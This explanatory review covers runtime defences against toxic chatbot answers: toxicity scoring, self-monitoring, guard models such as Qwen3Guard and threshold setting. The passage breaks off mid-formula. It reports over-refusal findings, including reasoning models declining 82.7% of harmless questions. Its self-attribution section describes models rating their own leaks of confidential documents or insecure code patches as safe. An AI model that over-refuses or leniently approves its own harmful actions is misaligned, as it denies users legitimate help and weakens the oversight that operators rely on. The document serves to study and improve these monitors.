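# Self-monitoring, external monitors and regeneration as defences against toxic outputs: cost and effectiveness

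## Toxic outputs, how they are scored, and the parts of a runtime defence

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. They learn those probabilities from very large collections of web text, which contain a good deal of abuse. Later training teaches them not to repeat it, and this usually works. For the remaining cases, companies that run such models often add a runtime defence, which checks answers while the model is in use and has a rule for what to do when one fails. Either the model that wrote the answer or a separate program can do the checking. The design of the defence determines how many bad answers it removes and how much computation and waiting time it adds.

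### Toxicity and harm

The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that builds tools for online discussion. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that readers will probably leave the conversation. Insults, threats and hateful remarks about a group qualify.

Harmfulness is broader than toxicity because it also includes dangerous help, whatever the tone. An assistant that answers a spreadsheet question with "work it out yourself, you idiot" is toxic, even though the answer doesn't help anyone do damage. If a user announces a plan to rob a neighbour's locked shed and the assistant politely explains how to get in, the answer is harmful but contains no rude words for a toxicity classifier to flag. Much of the recent research on runtime checks reports a harmful response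 rate, the share of answers that a judge model (a second language model with grading instructions) labels unsafe. This rate is not a reliable measure of toxicity, because a monitor that reliably catches burglary advice may be poor at catching insults.

Chatbots can give toxic answers even when the user is not hostile. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reported that in January 2026 a user asked Yuanbao, a chatbot run by the Chinese company Tencent, to debug and change some code. Its replies included "Get lost" and dismissed one request as "dumb". The user said this happened twice within two hours and that the requests contained no sensitive language. Tencent apologised, blamed a low-probability anomaly in the model's output, and said it had found no sign in its logs that a human had typed the replies. OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026) lists the case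 as an unprovoked AI incident. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) reported that a month later a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive New Year image and, after several rounds of changes, got an obscenity about his mother in place of the greeting.

### Scores, thresholds and averages

Anecdotes like these don't show how often toxic outputs occur. Measuring that requires scoring far more answers than people can read, so for most of the past decade researchers used Jigsaw's Perspective API, a free online service that takes a piece of text and returns a score between 0 and 1. In Google's tutorial *Get started with Perspective API*, a friendly greeting gets a low score and another sample comment gets 0.9. Researchers choose a threshold, usually 0.5, at which they count a text as toxic. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large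 Language Models* (2026) still follows that convention and calls scores of 0.5 and above the "Danger Zone".

Average toxicity is the mean score over all answers, and toxicity probability is the share of answers that score above the threshold. Ling and Chen (2024) report both in *Detoxification*, which tests self-monitoring alongside an external monitor. One measure can rise while the other falls. If nine answers score 0.05 and a tenth scores 0.95, average toxicity is 0.14 and toxicity probability is 10%. If all ten score 0.4, average toxicity rises to 0.4 but toxicity probability falls to zero.

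The second name, "toxicity probability", has a different meaning in older work, where it is the chance that a model produces at least one toxic text in 25 attempts at the same prompt. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, keep that meaning and call the share of individual texts that are toxic the "toxic fraction". A model with a 2% chance of toxicity on each attempt has a chance of 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%, of producing at least one toxic text in 25. The 2% is the relevant figure for an operator whose users each receive one answer.

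A Perspective score ranks texts usefully, but an operator can't take it at face value as the probability that a text is toxic. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of toxicity because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that Jigsaw normalised them against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, which no real stream of answers resembles. Suppose the score is exactly right on that collection, so that nine in ten texts scoring 0.9 are toxic. In a chatbot where 4% of answers are toxic, acceptable answers outnumber toxic ones by 24 to 1. If the two kinds of text otherwise look the same as before, the odds that an answer scoring 0.9 is toxic fall from 9:1 to 9:24, or about a 27% chance.

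Perspective's scores matched human judgment less closely on machine-written text than on human-written text. When Gehman and two co-authors rated samples by hand, their ratings correlated with Perspective's scores at 0.83 on human-written web documents and at 0.65 on text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

### How often models turn toxic

RealToxicityPrompts, a test set from Gehman and colleagues, is the historical standard for measuring toxic output. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt that the model has to continue. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic and about 77,000 are not.

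Gehman and colleagues had five models write 25 short continuations for each prompt. On the non-toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation ranged from 44% to 60%, depending on the model. For GPT-2 it was 48%, which implies a chance of about 2.6% per continuation if every prompt carried the same risk. The average chance per continuation would be higher if some prompts were much riskier than others, which is likely. The innocuous prompts that drew toxic continuations from every model tended to stop at an opening quotation mark or in the middle of a phrase such as "full of". Models learn how web text usually continues from such openings, and the usual continuation is sometimes toxic.

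Those models only continued text. Chatbots get further training to follow instructions and behave acceptably, and it helps a great deal. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared versions of the same models before and after such training. On non-toxic prompts the figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 20.3% to 2.6%. On toxic prompts it fell only from 98.8% to 62.8%. (They describe these percentages as average scores, but some are higher than the expected maximum score in the same table, so they must be shares of some kind, and it is unclear whether of answers or of prompts.)

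Ordinary prompts now seldom provoke toxic outputs. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) reports running the first 1,000 prompts of RealToxicityPrompts 100 times each through two newer models. Most prompts never produced a toxic output, though some did. For this reason, many studies now use only the hardest prompts, which is why their figures look alarming. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports toxic ratios between 34% and 40% for four instruction-trained models on prompts from the ToxiGen dataset, used as a deliberate stress test. Such ratios describe behaviour under provocation and don't estimate how often an ordinary user would see toxic output.

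The gain from safety training does not necessarily survive later changes to a model. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested instruction-trained models that developers had trained further to reason step by step, using 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and a neutral system prompt (the operator's standing instruction to the model). Expected toxicity, on Perspective's scale, rose from 17.7% to 41.9% in models trained on worked examples of reasoning, and to 31.4% in those trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The first group still averaged 40.9% when told outright to avoid toxic content. An operator who relies on a model's safety training therefore has reason to measure toxicity again after every further round of training.

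The best figures for ordinary use come from logs. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations from five platforms, between 3.0% and 5.8% of conversations contained a toxic model response, depending on the detector. The per-answer rate must be lower, since most of these conversations presumably contain acceptable answers too. Between 6.8% and 9.7% of conversations contained toxic text from the user.

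### The closure of Perspective

Most of the older figures, and several of the recent ones, depend on Perspective, a Jigsaw service that is due to close. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of operation and offers no direct help with migration. Prompted by the closure, Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of those papers and to filter training text in 29.

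One of their complaints is that Jigsaw updated the model behind the service without version numbers or a full record of changes, so the same text could get a different score a year later. Pozzobon and colleagues had already measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the prompts had not changed. Rescoring the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd. If researchers compare a new detoxification method with its competitors' published scores, the new method can therefore look better merely because it was scored later.

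Researchers also drew conclusions that Perspective could not support. Hartmann and colleagues found papers that set out to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, but measured it with the general toxicity score. Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity, which much rude text does not do. Perspective also flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and missed veiled hatred that readers need background knowledge to recognise. It scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation did not mention, so a long chatbot answer that turned abusive after that point could pass.

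The most serious criticism of relying on Perspective is that the evaluation becomes circular. Researchers used Perspective to label training data, to filter the text that models learned from, and to grade the finished systems, so a system that had learned Perspective's mistakes would still score well. Runtime defences have the same problem if the monitor that flags answers also measures how many toxic answers remain. The measurement will overstate how well the monitor works because it leaves out the toxic answers the monitor missed.

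Hartmann and colleagues are arguing a position, but they concede that Perspective's faults are so well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be worse. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights and a fixed version. They have also released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets to give old results a fixed point of comparison.

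### Recall, false positives and rare events

Whichever scorer is used, a monitor can make two kinds of mistake: passing a toxic answer or flagging an acceptable one. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 40 are toxic, and a monitor sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Acceptable answers | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| All answers | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

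Recall is the share of toxic answers that the monitor flags, here 36 out of 40, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags, here 48 out of 960, or 5%. Even at these rates, more than half of the 84 flagged answers were acceptable, because there were 24 times as many acceptable answers as toxic ones.

Lowering this monitor's false-positive rate would make its flags more reliable than raising its recall would. At a rate of 1%, it would flag about 10 acceptable answers instead of 48, and nearly four in five flags would be right. Perfect recall would catch only four more toxic answers. False alarms make up a larger share of flags when toxic answers are rarer. If one answer in 1,000 is toxic, then among 100,000 answers the original monitor catches 90 of the 100 toxic ones and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than two flags in a hundred are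 right. Better safety training therefore lowers the share of flags that are right, because it reduces the number of toxic answers while the monitor still flags acceptable ones at the same rate.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the operator responds to it. If the operator replaces every flagged answer with a fixed refusal, 48 users lose an answer they should have had. This is over-refusal, which means declining a request that deserved an answer. Over-refusals and false positives overlap but are not the same. In the Yuanbao case, a monitor would have been right to flag "Get lost", but refusing to debug the code would still have been an over-refusal, because there was nothing wrong with the request. Models also over-refuse without a monitor. Kini and colleagues tested reasoning models that had been trained on worked examples. These models declined 82.7% of harmless questions about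 everyday ethics, compared with 0.5% for the models they came from.

A toxicity score cannot detect over-defensiveness, because a chatbot that refuses everything has a toxicity probability of zero. Ling and Chen therefore say a defence should avoid both toxicity and over-defensiveness. A fair test also has to count the answers lost to unnecessary refusals.

### Three choices in a runtime defence

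The operator of a runtime defence has to choose what judges the model's answers. In self-monitoring, the model that wrote the answer also judges whether it is acceptable. An external monitor is a separate classifier or model that judges the answer instead. It may be a small classifier trained on labelled comments, as Perspective was, or a guard model, which is a language model trained for the purpose. An option that needs less compute is an activation probe, a very small classifier that takes as input the internal numbers the generating model computes as it writes.

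The operator also has to decide whether the monitor checks an answer after it is finished or while the model is still writing. One complete check of an answer is called a detection pass. Many chatbots show text to the user piece by piece (streaming), so a late check may come after the user has read the toxic text.

A runtime defence can block a flagged answer, replacing it with a fixed refusal, or regenerate it by asking the model for a new answer to the same request. In one-shot regeneration, the version Ling and Chen tested, the model regenerates only once and the user gets the second answer unchecked. Residual toxicity is the toxic text that still reaches users, measured as a share of delivered answers.

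How to detect toxic answers and what to do with them are largely separate decisions. An operator can pair self-monitoring with blocking, or a guard model with regeneration, and change either part independently. Regeneration is a response to detection, so it needs self-monitoring or an external monitor to identify which answers to replace, although comparisons sometimes list all three as alternatives. Without a monitor, an operator could only regenerate every answer or a random selection, and a new answer from the same model under the same instructions is as likely to be toxic as the one it replaced.

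## Self-monitoring: the model judges its own answer

In self-monitoring, the model checks each of its own answers before the user sees it. The operator's software sends the draft back to the model with a question about whether it is acceptable, then delivers or replaces it depending on the result. If a draft begins, "Only an idiot would need this explained", the software might add the prompt, "Is this text toxic? Reply yes or no." If the model wrongly outputs "no", the software delivers the insulting answer to the user.

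### Where the question goes

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers showing which parts came from the user and which from the assistant. The operator can put the question asking the model to judge its answer in any of three places in this text.

In a same-reply check, the model follows one instruction to write an answer and then rate it in the same reply. In a later-turn check, the model finishes its answer and the software adds a message to the same conversation, such as "Is your answer above toxic?" In a fresh-context check, the software opens a new conversation and pastes the answer into the user's message as text to judge. The same model judges the answer in all three checks, but in a fresh context the layout of the conversation doesn't mark the text as the model's own work.

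Using a fresh context takes more compute, because the model has to process the answer again as new input. The operator also has to decide whether to include the user's request. Without it, the model can't judge an answer such as "Yes, all of them", which could be about library books or an ethnic group. But including the request gives a hostile user a way to influence the judge, as *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out. The study also compares ordinary models with a guard model and commercial moderation services.

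### The case for self-monitoring

Self-monitoring is practical because the model that writes the answer also judges it, so the operator does not have to train anything or keep a second model in memory. Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, estimate that adding LlamaGuard, Meta's guard model, roughly doubles the memory that an 8-billion-parameter model needs. An operator who wants a stricter definition of toxicity can rewrite the question put to the model instead of collecting new labels, as a trained classifier may require. Of the nine detoxification methods that *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* compares, only its own self-reflective method needs neither an external component nor human intervention.

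The model also has the same command of languages, slang and context when it judges an answer as when it writes one, whereas a small classifier trained on web comments may miss an insult that depends on any of these. Self-monitoring therefore works poorly when the model itself is weak.

A model can often recognise that an answer it has just written is harmful, because judging an answer is a different task from writing one. During writing, a provocative prompt or a bad opening can lead the model into abuse one likely word at a time. When it judges, it has the whole answer and a direct question about it. Phan and colleagues tested this by measuring how much probability each model gave to the word "harmful" as a description of its own text. The probability was generally near zero on ordinary tasks such as summaries and much higher on harmful answers. Even a version of Llama 3.1 without safety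 training separated the two reasonably well.

### LLM Self Defense

In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) used the simplest form of self-monitoring, a fresh-context check, to catch harmful answers. They pasted each answer into a new prompt that asked, "Does the following text contain harmful content", and told the model to reply that the text was or was not harmful. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 7B, both now long out of date, on 50 harmful and 50 benign answers from each model. Each model judged its own answers and the other's.

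Llama 2's false-positive rate differed greatly depending on whether the prompt put the question before or after the answer.

| Judge | Writer of the answers | Recall, question last | False positives, question first | False positives, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 98% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 80% | 38% |

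When the question about harm came before the text, Llama 2 even flagged an answer about how to open a spreadsheet. Phute and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming overcautious when it is told to look for harm before it reads the text. Llama 2 flagged its own benign answers less often than GPT-3.5's, but the two sets contained different answers, so this doesn't show that it favoured its own work.

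The sample is too small to support much confidence in Phute and colleagues' conclusion that the check reduces the success of attacks to "virtually 0". If a monitor catches 49 of 50 harmful answers, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. The test was also easy, because the researchers had hand-picked explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2, and half of all the answers were harmful. In a chatbot where one answer in 100 is harmful, Llama 2's rates on its own text would produce about 89 false alarms for every 10 correct flags. The figures also measure harm in general rather than toxicity, since the test answers included instructions for making explosives as well as racist propaganda.

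Llama 2 sometimes gave replies other than the two permitted, so the researchers had to sort its replies by hand. An operator can avoid this by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the two permitted replies, without generating any text.

### Progressive Self-Reflection

Phan and colleagues read the verdict in this way while the model is still writing. Their method, Progressive Self-Reflection, interrupts the answer every 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and inserts the sentence "Let me check if the generated text is harmless or harmful", followed by the text so far and the word "is". It then compares the probabilities of "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word. If "harmless" is at least as likely, the software removes the inserted words and the model continues. If "harmful" is more likely, the software deletes everything after the last point that passed the check,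 and the model either writes a different continuation from there or gives a safe refusal.

Most of the reduction in harmful responses comes from the first check. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the harmful response rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 77.5% with no checks to 11.1% with one. Checking to the end of the answer reduced it to 5.9%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the corresponding rates were 44.4%, 6.8% and 3.2%.

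Self-monitoring works only when the model can recognise the harm, because more checks can't help much if it gives the wrong verdict each time. Requests disguised as language games got harmful answers from Llama 88.6% of the time without checks and 85.2% with one check. When checks continued to the end of the answer, the rate was still 46.2% for Llama and 84.8% for Qwen.

Phan and colleagues also compared their method with six external guardrails on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The strongest was NemoGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard model from Nvidia. It let through fewer harmful answers on three of the six test sets, self-checking to the end let through fewer on two, and they tied on one. (The paper's text gives NemoGuard two wins and three losses, but its table shows the reverse.) A model checking itself can therefore come close to a good guard model without the extra memory.

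Frequent checks take time, so Phan and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the request how many checks an answer needs. They also tested whether the checks made the model worse at ordinary tasks, and its scores on summaries, mathematics and exam questions hardly changed. But few answers to such tasks look harmful, so these scores are weak evidence of how often the model would refuse legitimate questions about abuse or violence.

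### Self-attribution bias

Phute and colleagues used a fresh context, but later-turn and same-reply checks are easier to build, and a later-turn check can reuse computation from the original conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, March 2026) examines whether these checks work as well as one in a fresh context. It defines self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model itself took it.

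The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on four main datasets. In one, the models wrote patches (code changes) for faults in real software projects, and the projects' own tests showed which patches worked. In another, the researchers hid comments in the code that steered models towards insecure patches, and kept only the patches that followed those comments. The other two datasets tested tool use. One had 200 prepared scenarios with threats such as phishing emails and malware pop-ups, and the other put a model in charge of a company's email, where it could leak confidential documents. The researchers then compared how models rated the same action when it was presented as their own work, either in the same reply or in an earlier turn, and when it was presented as text in a fresh context.

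A statistic called AUROC measured how well the monitor's ratings separated working patches from failing ones. It is the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a monitor that guesses scores 0.5. The score was 0.99 with a fresh-context check, 0.92 with a later-turn check and 0.89 with a same-reply check.

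AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so uniform leniency can't explain these falls. If a monitor added two points to every rating, the order would stay the same and the operator could fix the problem by raising the threshold. Instead, ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. Suppose a fresh-context check gives a working patch 9 out of 10 and a failing one 3, and a later-turn check gives them 9 and 7. A threshold between 7 and 9 would still separate this pair, but the gap is much smaller, and some other failing patches will now score higher than working ones.

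The bias also affected decisions. In one test with the insecure patches, a monitor was five times as likely to approve the patch when the conversation presented it as the monitor's own. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Reversals this large were uncommon, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, a forerunner of the study, reports a more typical shift in which models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after researchers had forced them to click it than when they judged the click in isolation.

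Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before giving its verdict in the insecure-code test and found no consistent effect on the bias.

### Telling the model who wrote the text

Khullar and colleagues tested whether being told that it wrote a text makes a model rate the text more leniently. Some of their fresh-context prompts said that the model had written the patch, some said that another model had, and some didn't mention authorship. A given model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Large shifts appeared only when the patch was in the conversation as the model's own earlier output.

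Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that telling a judge whose work it is rating does affect the score, in tests with ten newer models. The judges rated sets of story ingredients that models had picked from a fixed list, so no judge could recognise its own writing style. The researchers labelled the same set either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The label "your own" raised the average score by 0.43 points on a 1-to-7 scale, whoever had made the selection.

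The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of Chae and colleagues' scale, and half a point is 5% of Khullar and colleagues' scale. Both are small beside a fall from 9 to 0. The direction of the effect can also vary. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label "your own" raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility. An operator loses nothing by writing "the following text" instead of "your answer", but this won't remove the bias if the answer still appears in an earlier turn.

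### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed collection of labelled examples written by other models or people. This lets them give every monitor the same examples and label them only once. To test a later-turn check, they insert each example into the conversation as though the model had written it.

Self-attribution bias is often weak or absent in such a test. When Khullar and colleagues used patches from another model, the same-reply and later-turn formats both had an AUROC of 0.99, the same as a fresh context. With patches the monitor had written itself, the scores were 0.89 and 0.92, as noted above. A developer who relied on the fixed collection would conclude that the cheaper formats were as good as a fresh context. They might also set a threshold that catches far fewer bad answers in use than in testing.

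The reason for the difference is uncertain. Khullar and colleagues think that models somehow recognise their own output. This would also explain why the bias sometimes weakens after long reasoning, since an answer may look less like the model's own if the reasoning is missing from the conversation when the model rates it. An exception to the pattern is that ratings also shifted in the 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, where the models had not chosen the actions.

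The safest test therefore uses answers the monitored model has just written and puts the question where it will appear in the finished product. This test requires new labels whenever the model changes, which is presumably why developers avoid it.

The simplest fix for the bias itself is to move the answer into a fresh context. In the discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias* on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers posted a comparison showing that models in a fresh context were hardly more lenient towards their own code than towards other models' code. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), a small study in which Claude Opus 4.6 looked for 150 planted errors in code, documents and presentation scripts, provides some support. A review in a fresh session did better than a second review in the original session, but not reliably better than a single review there. This is weak evidence either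 way, because Song planted the errors and the model was therefore not judging its own mistakes. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that such a test would understate the benefit of a fresh context.

### Self-preference is a different bias

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own text over text by others. Measuring it requires comparing different texts, and a model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Self-attribution bias occurs when a model rates the same text differently depending on where it appears in the conversation, so differences in quality can't explain it. Judging the text in a fresh context removes the cue that causes self-attribution bias, but a model could still favour its own text.

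Researchers disagree about how much models favour their own answers when judging. Earlier studies counted how often a judge chose its own wrong answer over another model's right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that a model that can't solve a problem is also likely to be bad at judging solutions to it. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question, and the judges chose that one nearly as often. On average, this difficulty in judging accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

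*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) still found some self-preference bias when models gave yes-or-no verdicts on requirements that a program could verify, such as whether a text contained no commas. When an output failed a requirement, a judge could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the judge had written it. On a set of medical conversations, the bias was stronger for criteria describing faults than for those describing merits, and stronger for communication than for accuracy. Toxicity is a fault in communication, so toxicity checks may be more exposed to this bias than most, though the study did not test them.

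Roytburg and colleagues' correction is less reassuring for an operator than it sounds, because a model can approve its own toxic output without favouring it. If the model hasn't learned that a phrase is a slur, it may write the phrase and then approve it for the same reason. A separate monitor could catch the slur if its training covered the phrase.

### Evidence from ordinary text

Khullar and colleagues' main tests concern code and tool use, and none of their tests measures toxicity. The two closest tests concern ethical questions, and their results conflict.

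In one test, models rated the harmfulness of essays about ethical dilemmas, first as neutral text and then as though they had written the essays themselves. In the study's ranking of models by average shift, seven of the ten became stricter, including Google's Gemma 3 27B, by 2.42 points out of 10. The other three became more lenient, by at most 0.74 points. The average shift across all ten was about half a point towards strictness, although the study's main text describes shifts towards leniency as more common. The models had not written these essays, so by the study's own argument this test was likely to miss the bias.

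In the other test, models wrote short stories in response to dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and then rated how harmful the stories were. The models did tend to be more lenient towards their own stories than towards other models' stories when the conversation presented each story as their own. This resembles the results for code, and it is the better guide to how a chatbot would check its own answers. But a harmful story about a family quarrel differs from an insult aimed at the user. It is reasonable to expect some self-attribution bias in toxicity checks, but not to assume that it is as large as in code review.

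### When the check repeats the toxic words

A self-check can also fail after reaching the right verdict. Suppose a draft calls the user "a worthless idiot". When asked to check it, the model quotes the insult to explain why the draft is toxic, then adds a polite replacement. If the software delivers the whole output, the user still reads the insult.

Llama-3's toxicity scores were worse with self-checking than without it. Ling and Chen looked into why and found that the model had correctly identified toxic text but repeated the toxic content in its reasoning, which was included in the answer.

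Such cases are also hard to score. Ling and Chen noticed that Llama-3 sometimes refused to continue a toxic prompt but quoted part of it in the refusal, which Perspective then scored as toxic. They argue that these refusals should count as successes. That seems fair when the model quotes the user's own words, but it is harder to defend when the model quotes toxic words from its discarded draft, because the user would never have seen them without the check.

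The remedy is to keep the check separate from the answer. This is easy with a later-turn or fresh-context check, because the verdict is a separate piece of text that the software can read and discard. With a same-reply check, the software has to remove the verdict and any explanation before delivering the reply, and it may cut in the wrong place if the model departs from the expected format. Asking for a one-word verdict keeps the model from quoting the answer in its verdict. If the operator wants an explanation for its records, the software can store it where the user won't see it and request the replacement answer in a separate call that leaves the explanation out.

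## External monitors: a separate classifier judges the answer

An external monitor didn't write the answer it judges, so self-attribution bias doesn't arise, and its separate training may cover slurs that the chatbot misses. However, the operator has to run a second model and either accept its developers' definition of a bad answer or write and test a new one.

### Three kinds of monitor

The oldest kind of external monitor is a small toxicity scorer, such as Perspective. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind used one to filter generated text. They made it by fine-tuning (training further) BERT, an early Google language model well suited to classification. Such scorers are fast, need little compute, and measure toxicity rather than harm in general. But changing their definition of toxicity requires new labelled data, and their input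 usually includes the answer but not the user's request.

A guard model is a larger language model fine-tuned on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. It reads the user's request, the answer and a written policy that lists what counts as unsafe. Most guard models cover many kinds of harm, including toxicity.

An operator can also prompt a general-purpose model to judge the answer. This works like a fresh-context self-check with a different model as the judge, and it is just as easy to set up and change. It usually costs more per check than a guard model, which is already fine-tuned for the task, because general-purpose models tend to be larger and need long instructions or examples.

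### How Qwen3Guard was built

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The generative version reads a complete answer and then writes its verdict as text, while the streaming version scores an answer as the chatbot writes it. Both come in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The team started with a written policy that has eight categories of harmful answer, from violence to copyright violation, but no separate category for toxicity. Insults, threats, harassment and hate speech fall under "unethical acts", together with stereotypes, defamation and extremism. An operator who only wants to stop toxic answers can act on this category alone, but will still get some flags on politely worded text.

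The team then collected about 1.19 million labelled examples, roughly 59% of them answers and the rest user prompts. Models with safety training seldom write harmful answers, so the team got these from models without it. They also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that Qwen3Guard wouldn't learn to associate the word "make" with harm. Several Qwen models labelled the examples by vote, and their labels agreed well with a small set of human labels. If the Qwen models all miss the same kind of harm, however, Qwen3Guard has probably learned to miss it too, which would make it a less independent check on a Qwen chatbot than on another company's.

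Finally, the team fine-tuned ordinary Qwen3 chat models on these examples. In use, the operator's software gives the guard a prompt containing the policy, the conversation and the required format. The guard replies with a severity level, a category and a line indicating whether the answer was a refusal. The refusal line is useful because a refusal that quotes a toxic prompt can get a high toxicity score, as Ling and Chen found with Llama-3.

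### The "controversial" class

Qwen3Guard has three severity levels: safe, unsafe and controversial. An answer is controversial if its harmfulness depends on the context or on the operator's policy. Controversial answers count as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

The team had few examples that people had labelled controversial, so they used disagreement between classifiers to find more. They split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, using different mixes of safe and unsafe examples to make one model stricter than the other. (The report describes the strict model as the one trained with extra safe examples, which contradicts its earlier finding that extra safe examples make a model more permissive.) Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and the team labelled an example controversial if the two models disagreed on it. The label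 therefore marks text close to a classifier's dividing line, which may not be the same as text that people would argue about.

### How well it classifies answers

The Qwen Team measured accuracy with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flags that are right). A monitor needs both to be high to score well. The table gives average F1 scores on seven English sets of model answers, which cover harm in general, and scores on the English part of RTP-LX, a multilingual version of RealToxicityPrompts. RTP-LX is more specific to toxicity, but it consists of prompts rather than answers.

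| Guard model | Harmful answers, average F1 | Toxic prompts, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 83.6 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 82.4 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | 81.6 | 90.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 79.9 | 93.9 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 78.1 | 95.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 70.7 | 50.0 |

(The published average for the 8B model on answers is 83.9, but it uses whichever mode did better on each test set. An operator has to pick one mode in advance.)

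Qwen3Guard was best at detecting harmful answers, and its smallest version beat guards more than ten times its size. But WildGuard and NemoGuard did better on toxic prompts in English, and Llama Guard 3 did far worse on them than expected from its score on harmful answers. A guard's ranking on harmful answers is therefore a poor predictor of how well it detects toxicity.

Strict and loose modes score almost the same on harmful answers but very differently on toxic prompts. In 30 less common languages, the 8B Qwen3Guard model averaged 83.9 in strict mode and 43.9 in loose mode. Switching to loose mode can only remove flags, so the large drop means that the model had classed much of the toxic text as merely controversial. Strict mode is probably the better choice for an operator who wants to stop toxicity, though loose mode may suit other harms.

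A guard's verdict also doesn't measure whether an answer is useful. When the team trained a small Qwen model with Qwen3Guard's approval as its only reward, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Adding a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusals lowered the refusal rate to 5.3%, and another guard model still rated 98.1% of the answers safe.

Another weakness of F1 scores is that they depend on how common harmful answers are in the test. A monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has an F1 of about 92 if half the answers are harmful, but only 58 if 4% are. An operator learns more from recall at a fixed false-positive rate, but measuring that requires setting a threshold.

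### Setting the threshold

As in a self-check, software can use the probability that a guard assigns to the word "unsafe" as a score. To set a threshold, the operator collects acceptable answers (the calibration set), scores them and picks the lowest threshold that flags no more than the target share of them, because a lower threshold catches more harmful answers.

If the calibration set is small, this simple method tends to exceed the target in use. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, correct for this with a method called conformal risk control, or CRC. Suppose the calibration set has n acceptable answers and a threshold flags k of them. CRC accepts the threshold only if

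(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

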